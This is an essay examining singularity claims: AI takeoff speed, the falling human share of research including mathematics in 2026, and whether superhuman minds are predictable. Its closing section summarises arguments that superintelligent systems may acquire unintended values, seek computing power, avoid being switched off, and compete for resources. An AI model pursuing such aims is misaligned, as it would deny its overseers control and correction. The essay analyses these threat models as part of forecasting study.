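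The other two senses can occur without a turning point, as they did with ships. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the largest British warships grew roughly along a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade before that date, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed around five times as much as any earlier ship. It came about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. Nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. The *Great Eastern* lost money until its owners sold it, and it was later used to lay telegraph cable.

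### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would advance in a sudden jump, on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion. Both expected machines to transform the world. Yudkowsky thought a small team would most likely build an AI able to rewrite its own code, which would then pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought this was unlikely but worth some people's attention. He expected the gains to spread across many firms whose tools improved together.

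Hanson's best example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, then using those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have helped. He argued that a tool needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

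Yudkowsky replied that AI projects could not pool their improvements like this. A program stores what it has learned in a form that programs of a different design cannot use. A system can also change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to a system built on different code. Improvements would therefore stay in the project that made them and compound there. He pointed out that AI projects at the time wrote most of their own code and shared almost nothing their programs had learned.

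The record since then favours Hanson on sharing. The leading companies all build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and they train on much of the same text. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's broad index of capability when it was released in November 2026, and about a week later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it. Yudkowsky did better on generality. He had argued that nobody would build a machine that matched people at, say, biology research but could learn no other job, just as no economy can make only toasters. Today a single model writes software, proves theorems and drafts contracts. Hanson had also expected the first human-level machines to be uploaded human brains, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than uploading.

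The evidence on how ideas spread between companies comes from a time when people did most of the research, and people publish papers and change jobs. Once AI does the research inside one company, fewer ideas may leak out, so the close race of 2026 is only weak evidence about what would happen during an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky also warned that an explosion might leave no time to react. He gave the example of a mass of plutonium in which each neutron almost immediately produces an average of 1.0006 new ones, so that its output can double in a tenth of a second. At a gain of 0.06% per generation, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so the output doubles this quickly only because each generation lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second. If a round of AI improvement took a month, the same gain per round would take 96 years to produce one doubling. A sudden explosion in AI requires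 much larger gains, much shorter rounds or both.

Hanson estimated the speed of the change from history instead. He counted three earlier occasions when the growth of the world economy sped up enormously: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his estimate, based on those cases, that the next transition would take roughly a decade, but objects that such a trend has no clear bearing on AI. It argues that a sensible person would judge whether one huge nuclear bomb on New York would wipe out humanity by working out what the bomb does, not by extrapolating from past events. The objection would be stronger if the causal models of AI progress agreed. Their estimates range from a few months to many decades, so three loosely similar cases still provide some evidence.

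The two men's disagreement has narrowed in one respect. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary human research may produce leaps large enough for a sudden jump, even without AI improving itself.

### Christiano's test

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradualist case in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. His main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and almost as useful, so if many people are trying to build the technology, someone will make the worse version first. AI that could transform the world in several years should therefore come before AI that could do it in one. According to AISafety.info, Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely, but expects the approach to it to be continuous and the final stages to be extremely fast.

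Christiano proposed a test, quoted by AI Impacts, that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. AI Impacts applied a general version of the test to estimates of past world output, checking whether output had ever doubled in some period without first doubling in a period four times as long. The cases it found are thousands of years old, including a probable one between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, a period for which the figures are little better than guesses.

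Yudkowsky's main counterexample to continuous acceleration is human evolution, since chimpanzees did not build even a rudimentary civilisation. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, and a trait that isn't selected for can change abruptly. AI companies, in contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution did not select for this ability, but he thinks the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce new abilities in many fields at once.

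The commercial history of AI fits Christiano's argument fairly well. Companies sold coding assistants for years before they could handle a day's work, and each version was somewhat more useful than the last. But this progress has hardly affected world output, as Yudkowsky predicted when he said that regulation and slow adoption would keep early AI from showing up in economic statistics until very late.

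Output is also a poor measure of whether AI itself has jumped. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and the rest grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, world output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, output rises by only 67% in the corresponding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI grows at a constant percentage rate in both cases.

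If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, and output begins to double every year soon afterwards, there is no longer time for a four-year doubling to come first. The takeoff would then fail Christiano's test even if each model had been a modest improvement on the one before.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect no break of any kind. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades, and left people in control. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slow process in which organisations adopt those products and rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with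 one large electric motor. The big gains came when they redesigned their factories around many small motors, which took about forty years.

AI use can be widespread without being intensive. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine. They also argue that developers often discover what a system lacks only by using it in real settings, as the makers of self-driving cars did over many years.

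Members of the AI Futures Project replied that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots long before their institutions decided how they should use them. A more important reply is that an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption fits the wider economy well, but it applies much less to a company that both invents the technology and is its most eager user. Anthropic, whose progress METR estimates has roughly doubled in speed, is such a company. But if AI research turns out to need a lot of experience from the outside world, slow adoption would also hold back the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

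Late in 2025 the two groups published a list of points they agreed on. One was that strong enough general AI, if developers built and deployed it in the near future, would not be a normal technology. They therefore disagree mainly about whether such AI is close.

### How often past technologies jumped

The AI Impacts study gives some idea of how unusual a jump would be. Its researchers measured a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend a development arrived. Suppose a quantity had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800 today. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called jumps of more than ten years substantial and jumps of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure plainly departed from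 it.

The researchers examined 38 trends:

| Type of jump | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|
| Substantial | 20 (53%) |
| Large | 15 (39%) |
| Large and robust | 12 (32%) |

Only ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. The most extreme was the development of the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosive power per unit of weight had risen from roughly half to twice that of TNT, and in 1945 it reached about 4,500 times that of TNT. Nuclear weapons relied on a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction with a threshold, and a huge research budget, all of which have some parallel in AI.

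The 32% figure is too high as an estimate for technology in general, since the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes the sample as heavily skewed towards them. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big jumps in 12 of 50 cases and supposes that perhaps a third of those would meet the stricter standard, which would be 8% of all the cases.

Jumps were also more common in features that few people were trying to maximise, such as the size of a ship, than in overall performance. The 16 trends in product features had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. This supports Christiano's claim that progress is smoother when many people compete over what is being measured. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. One was the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image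 recognition accuracy up to 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, won a leading competition, although that trend was only two years old by then.

But Grace noticed that the pace of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than progress at the old rate from a higher starting point.

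### Two records from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup.

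The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad index from Epoch AI, moved much more steadily over the same period. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, five points above the previous record and somewhat ahead of the trend. A five-point gain takes about four months at the usual pace. A model would have had to gain more than 140 points at once to count as a substantial jump by AI Impacts' standard.

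That standard cannot be applied to ARC-AGI-3, which had no history before March. Its scores could also have soared without any sudden change in the models. Suppose a game takes 50 steps and a single mistake loses it:

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Games solved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.63% | 73% |

The model improves by the same factor in every row, but its score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. The real test uses a different method to score games, but any test that requires many things to go right at once tends to show the same pattern.

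Scores flatten near the top of a test for an equally uninformative reason, which is that nobody can score above 100%. Annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, therefore had to shrink. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that returns were diminishing because those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose about fivefold. He also presented a smooth curve of falling loss as evidence that AI progress had no inflection point. He had calculated that curve from the growth of computing power and a scaling law, so it could not have shown one. OpenAI's measured loss has since turned sharply downwards.

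The Epoch index avoids the worst of these problems by combining tests of different difficulty, but combining them can also hide a real jump. If models suddenly became good at choosing research directions, and only a few of the tests measured that skill, the index would barely move.

### Why human level has no single date

OpenAI's model also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to the company's models. Whether AI had reached human level on this one test by November 2026 therefore depends on the software used with the model. AI performance varies far more across different kinds of work. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in August abandoned promising research ideas after brief, inconclusive trials.

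Suppose AI research needs three abilities, and AI's skill at each doubles every year. Today AI is eight times as good as a human researcher at programming, equally good at designing experiments and a quarter as good at choosing research directions. It passed human level at programming three years ago and will reach it at choosing directions in two years, when it will be 32 times as good as a person at programming. One could reasonably date the arrival of human-level AI to any point in those five years, and the first system to match people at everything would be far better than them at most things.

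Steady progress in each ability can still produce a jump in the result, as it did with aircraft. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, was about as fast as an ocean liner but could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft became faster over the next sixteen years, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when one crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. If poor judgement is what keeps AI from running its own research, the pace of research could rise just as abruptly once gradual improvement makes its judgement good enough.

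The handover in research would probably be less abrupt, because an AI that chooses research directions half as well as a person can still take over the easier choices, whereas an aeroplane that can fly only halfway across an ocean is of no use for crossing it. Grace thinks people who followed rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted the sudden jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Forecasters could do something similar for AI by tracking the research skills at which it is weakest, which an average over many benchmarks tends to hide.

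## When human progress becomes a small share of the total

Under the strong singularity claim, human-paced progress eventually becomes insignificant, whether AI advances suddenly or gradually. People could keep making discoveries as fast as ever and still account for very little of the total. Testing the claim requires choosing a measure of progress and comparing the human contribution with the total.

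### How quickly the human share could fall

Suppose AI now does 1% as much research as people do, and AI research effort grows tenfold a year while human effort grows 4%. AI would do about 10% as much as people after one year, about 92% as much after two, and nearly nine times as much after three. Over those three years, human research would grow by 12%, but its share of the total would fall from 99% to 10%.

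The starting level matters less than the growth rate. If AI began at 0.01% instead of 1%, the same thing would happen about two years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated the growth rate from two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year. For the decade after AI matches the total human research effort, they consider a range from fivefold growth a year, if training runs can't get any larger and no software feedback loop starts, to 25-fold.

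The table applies these rates to the example, with AI again starting at 1% of human effort. It gives the human share of all research effort:

| Years from the start | AI effort grows 5-fold a year | 10-fold | 25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 91% | 81% |
| 2 | 81% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 47% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 16% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

These figures are based on the assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort. If effective effort grew as slowly as the number of experiments did in the OpenAI data that Naam cites, a tenfold rise in AI labour would raise effective effort by only about 26%, and AI would take 24 years to catch up with people instead of two. That is probably too pessimistic about fully automated research, but the difference shows how much the timing depends on what each extra AI researcher adds.

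A share of progress is also harder to define than a share of effort. To allow for duplicated work, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the pace of progress rises with effort to the power 0.75. In the third year of the tenfold example, total effort is 9.9 times human effort, so progress is about 5.6 times as fast as people could manage alone. The human share could reasonably be put at 18%, the fraction of that progress people would make on their own, or at about 8%, the amount by which progress would slow if they all stopped working.

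### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a more concrete standard, "a century in a decade", meaning ten years in which technology advances as far as it would in a hundred years at the average pace of the past century. To illustrate, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then takes place in late 1925, the first Moon landing takes place in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

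People would not think any faster. Another way to picture it, they suggest, is a century with the usual amount of technological change in which everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day.

They use Jones's equation to calculate how much research effort this would take, applying it to the technology of the whole economy instead of AI software. Besides the 0.75 for returns to effort, they use a β of 2.4 for how quickly ideas become harder to find, based on Bloom and colleagues' data. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, productivity then grows 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Over a century, that multiplies productivity by about 3.5.

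To make progress ten times as fast immediately, the world would need about 21.5 times as many researchers. Their number would then have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because the easy ideas would run out ten times as quickly. After a decade, there would have to be about 600 times as many researchers as before the speedup. If the number rose steadily instead of jumping at the start, it would have to roughly double every year.

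Even fivefold growth a year is well above that. It raises research effort about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in the model brings more than 300 years' worth of progress. On these figures, the returns ratio for technology as a whole is only about 0.31, far too low for general research to sustain its own acceleration. The acceleration comes from the supply of AI researchers, which grows with better AI software and more chips.

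In that decade, people alone would have made ten years' worth of progress, about 3% of the total. By the end, they would be contributing less than a millionth of the research effort. These shares differ so much because ideas get harder to find, so an enormous increase in effort produces a much smaller increase in progress. In a decade that only just met the standard of a century's progress, people alone would have achieved a tenth as much, which is small, but "insignificant" seems too strong a word for it.

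The result also depends on how well extra researchers can work in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, still more than ten times the usual rate. But this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which they accept makes a century of progress in a decade uncertain.

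Slow experiments could hold progress back further. One reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and biology done by simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. That may be true, but calculating that average requires some way of weighing theorems against medicines.

### What counts as progress

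In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil tried to add up progress of every kind. He argued that each advance provides tools for the next, so the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. He concluded that the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years.

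A year of progress is not a well-defined unit. Kurzweil supported his law with charts of milestones, from the first life to the personal computer, in which the gaps shrink steadily towards the present. But people know recent history in more detail. Suppose a historian names ten milestones from between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, ten from between 1,000 and 100 years ago, and ten from between 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps shrink about tenfold at each stage, so the chart appears to show an acceleration that culminates now. A historian who chose milestones the same way in 1500 would have drawn the same chart, ending in 1500. Kurzweil later combined fifteen lists by different compilers, which corrects for one person's taste but not for a bias all the compilers share.

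Measuring particular technologies avoids this problem, but the results differ widely. The number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially for decades. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Life expectancy in the longest-lived country has risen by about three months a year since 1840, which is linear growth. Kurzweil's law describes computing well, which is important, but that does not mean everything people care about advances at the same pace.

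The effect of AI on discovery has been just as uneven. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 survey of public records, found that the discovery of software flaws had accelerated sharply. Developers disclosed 39 flaws in the encryption software OpenSSL by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though the evidence was still weak. But the survey found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year.

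Even within security, the rate of growth depends on the measure. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly recorded flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%.

The survey suggests several reasons for the differences between fields. People may have spent more on searching for flaws, some problems may suit language models better, and AI companies may be keeping their own algorithmic discoveries secret. It also notes that most scientists' work cannot be reduced to a single number, and that the problems that can be usually have answers that are easy to check. AI does best on such problems, so measurements based on them are likely to overstate its share of research as a whole.

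### Economic growth

Economists add up unlike things by valuing them at market prices. The total, economic output, leaves out much that matters, but people have estimated it, or at least population, over very long periods.

Michael Kremer explained the long acceleration of past growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, a larger population has more ideas, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Better technology produces more food, and the population grows until people are about as poor as before. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, so the population follows the earlier growth equation with an exponent of 2 and reaches infinity at a finite date.

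Kremer found that population growth rose roughly in line with population for most of history. He also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. By 1500, the larger regions generally had denser populations and more advanced technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This pattern fits the model, but it is not strong evidence because there were only five regions and they differed in much besides size.

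The hyperbola that von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960 is almost the same curve. They put world population at 179 billion divided by the 0.99 power of the number of years left until late 2026. The date when their formula makes population infinite has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. In Kremer's terms, falling birth rates broke the link between better technology and a larger population. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%.

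Supporters of the singularity argument think AI could restore the feedback loop between output and the workforce, because extra output can pay for more AI workers, as it once fed more people. On this view, growth of a few per cent a year is an interruption in a much longer acceleration. The theory is coherent, but historical data cannot confirm that a loop that once worked through births would also work through chips and power stations.

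The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an acceleration had begun in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. Suppose productivity grows 10% a year in computing and 1% a year elsewhere. If computing makes up 5% of the economy, overall growth is about 1.5%, and if its share rises to half, growth is 5.5%. But as computing gets cheaper, its share may shrink, as farming's did, and overall growth would fall towards 1%.

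Nordhaus derived a set of tests from this. Before a singularity, the share of spending on information technology should rise, and so should the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. Productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. A few trends, including capital's share of income, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that a singularity would be many decades off.

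Nordhaus's data predate current AI systems, so they are weak evidence about the next few years. His tests would also be slow to detect an explosion that began inside a few AI companies. They are still a good check on the strong claim, because if wages, productivity and the division of income all behave as they did before, human-paced progress has not become insignificant.

Slow adoption is a common reason to expect them to do so, and it is central to the view of AI as a normal technology. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) that countries had adopted fifteen major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, although newer ones spread faster. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that over ten years companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks and save about 14% of the cost of each,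 for a total productivity gain of less than 0.7%. His calculation covers existing tasks and leaves out any new science that AI might produce, which is the main source of growth in the singularity argument.

Friction in adoption can delay the effect or limit it permanently, depending on the kind of friction. If people always adopt inventions twenty years late, an explosion in technology is followed twenty years later by an equally steep one in daily life. If organisations can absorb only so much change each year, daily life never catches up, however fast research moves. Many human procedures impose this second kind of limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law requires at least fifteen days' public notice, which a better vaccine would not have shortened. Governments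 could change such rules, and AI could take over some of the work, but people would have to agree to both.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best available test of the claim that machines can reduce human progress to a small share of the total. Mathematical research needs no laboratories and little regulatory approval, and people compiled long lists of open problems before AI could solve them.

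*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them, and reports that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The average over those 34 years was less than one a year and the record was four, so the recent pace is at least 68 times the old average and 16 times the record. At their record pace, mathematicians would have resolved two of these problems in six months, so on this measure progress at the human pace is already about 6% of the total or less.

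The pace cannot continue on this list, because the 68 remaining problems would run out in about thirteen months. The problems had also built up over many decades, so part of the surge comes from clearing a backlog. To tell whether mathematics has permanently sped up, one would need to know how quickly people and machines pose new problems of similar importance.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that about 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. They also report that 90 were on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems, and that at least three were worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of use of OpenAI's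 best public service, which they estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000.

A website built by an 18-year-old student lets volunteers point their own AI agents at open math problems. It counted 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that many came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, not from famous conjectures, and that some agents had correctly proved a badly worded version of the question. The human counts have flaws too. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on the main list between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier without the list's editor knowing.

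Credit can be hard to divide even for a single theorem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models in November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right situation in which to apply them, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. There is no formula for converting his direction and Claude's large share of the proof into percentages of credit.

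Many mathematicians object to measuring progress by counting solved problems. In September, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They accept that AI can solve major problems. They write that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. If solutions appear faster than people can do this, the number of solved problems is no longer a good measure of how much anyone has understood. The medallists fear that mass-producing solutions could even destroy the conditions that new ideas need, partly because students learn to do research by working on open problems.

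The view that mathematics aims at human understanding is an old one. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." By that standard, the pace of mathematics in 2026 depended on how quickly people could absorb the results. OpenAI's October release alone contained more than 700 papers, many over 100 pages long.

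*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two criticisms of the medallists. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they do not fully understand. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. He writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

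Doğan criticizes how the profession measured itself, which does not refute the medallists' main point. Nguyen's criticism is harder for them to answer, because a community can make progress with results that no member fully understands. If only human understanding counts, the human share of mathematical progress is 100% by definition, however much the machines do. A fairer test would compare how quickly people learn new mathematics when they have AI and when they don't. AI may well speed up learning by simplifying and explaining proofs, but people still have to learn the mathematics themselves.

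### A small share can still be valuable

People's share of output measures how much they contribute relative to machines, not what their work is worth or what would happen without it. For example, American farms produce about 1% of the country's economic output, but the other 99% depends on people having enough to eat.

Human research could end up in a similar position if it supplies something that AI cannot. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One was a faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he still expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field. If so, the people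 who make sense of the results add much of the value, but a count of theorems doesn't measure their contribution.

Aaronson allows that people could leave the understanding and application to AI as well. If AI could do every part of the work, an additional human researcher would still add something to the total, but nobody would pay the researcher more than the cost of running an AI that did the same job. That cost could fall below what a person needs to live on.

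Some work is also valuable because a person does it. djbinder contrasts mathematicians with professional Go players, who can keep competing with one another however strong machines become. Mathematics has less of this protection because its results accumulate and a theorem needs to be proved only once. Teaching and learning are closer to Go, since each new student has to understand the proof, even if a machine found it.

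## Whether events past that point can be predicted

Vernor Vinge's event horizon claim, in its strong form, is that nobody can predict anything about the world after machines become more intelligent than people. This doesn't follow from people contributing very little to progress, because they could still foresee where it was heading.

### Vinge's argument

In his 1993 paper, Vinge argued mainly by analogy with animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because "the world acts as its own simulator" and tests each variation on living creatures. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. He argued that machines that could run such tests much faster than people would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. Elsewhere he compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people.

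Vinge also drew on the experience of writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology could do. He reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set such stories millions of years ahead. If superhuman minds were only decades away, even a story about people settling other planets would take place after those minds arrived. In novels such as *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge avoided the problem by inventing a galaxy where the laws of nature keep superhuman intelligence out of some regions.

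The wall that science fiction writers describe is good evidence that superhuman characters are hard to write. But a forecaster has an easier job than a novelist, because the forecaster may only need to know whether a superhuman mind's plans will work, without having to supply its thoughts and plans.

Some superhuman minds would also be easier to predict than others. Vinge called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it thinks like a person but faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. People could not keep up, but with a recording and enough time they could follow any particular thought.

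A strongly superhuman mind would think better than a human mind, as well as faster. Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed would produce human insight, an example Walsh later used too, but he added that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result. He thought strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate much faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves.

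### What a weaker chess player can foresee

The strong claim assumes that predicting a mind requires being at least as intelligent as it is, as in the Deep Blue analogy from Yudkowsky's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

In chess, the premise that a weaker player cannot predict a stronger one is roughly true of moves but not of results. Under the Elo system, a player rated 200 points below an opponent should score about 24% over many games, counting a draw as half a win. That falls to about 1% at 800 points below and 0.1% at 1,200. As the gap widens, the weaker player understands less of the stronger one's play but can predict the winner more confidently.

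This works because chess has a known goal and fixed rules. People might not know what a superhuman mind wanted, or which of their assumptions about the world it could get around. Even when people know the goal, they can't always predict the result. Someone who had watched AI improve at mathematics could have predicted that it would settle the Jacobian conjecture, without knowing whether it would find a proof or, as happened, help find a counterexample.

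### Goals, competition and physical law

Some of the best attempts to predict what superhuman minds would do come from a 1998 symposium. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment because conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine it critically. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and a two-week mailing-list discussion followed. An anthology later reprinted eight of the comments under the same title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

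In his comment, Nick Bostrom argued that because people will build the first superintelligences, they should be able to influence what those systems value. A powerful enough system would then arrange the world to suit its values. Bostrom proposed that the future might contain a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to a world with as much as possible of whatever its rulers valued. One would predict the outcome by asking what the most influential people wanted when they built the system.

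Bostrom accepted that the builders might make a serious mistake and give the system values they did not intend. This problem looks more important now than it did in 1998, because developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals into them, and cannot fully check what goals result. He also pointed out that knowing a system's values might not be enough to predict what it would do. If its goal were to create as much pleasure as possible, people might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would achieve this, or to imagine what living in the result would be like.

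Some aims are useful for almost any goal, so a forecaster may be able to predict them without knowing a system's goal. A system whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to prove theorems can both do more with extra computing power, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would expand into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

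Such reasoning predicts which direction a system will go in, but not how far. A system with a modest goal might stop once it had enough resources. One that cared about obeying its owners might let them switch it off.

Hutter instead bases his predictions on competition. If many AI systems compete for limited computing power, those that pursue it most effectively will spread, whatever their designers intended. Eventually most systems will seek more resources, and they will be hostile to one another only when they benefit from it. Bostrom also expected economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, though he suspected there might not be several of them. The argument does not apply to a single dominant system or a tightly controlled society. It also gives no way to predict the winner among evenly matched competitors, because the chess forecast works only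 when one side is much stronger.

Physical laws apply to every mind, however intelligent. If nothing can travel faster than light, nothing that leaves Earth this century can reach the centre of the galaxy, about 26,000 light years away, before about the year 28,000. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued at the symposium that people can discover such limits without knowing what technologies will exist. In 1982, for example, physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

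Physical limits rule out some futures but are little help in predicting which of the others will happen. Nielsen was unsure whether people could say much about the politics or economics of a world with superintelligence, since both are already hard to forecast.

### Whether people could understand superhuman minds

Robin Hanson objected to the comparison with goldfish, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People have general language and several sciences of mind, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind, especially if someone explains it. Groups of people already manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson expected the future to get gradually harder to predict the further ahead people look, as it always has, with no point where prediction suddenly becomes impossible. He noted that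 Vinge had used current ideas about minds to work out how strange future minds might be.

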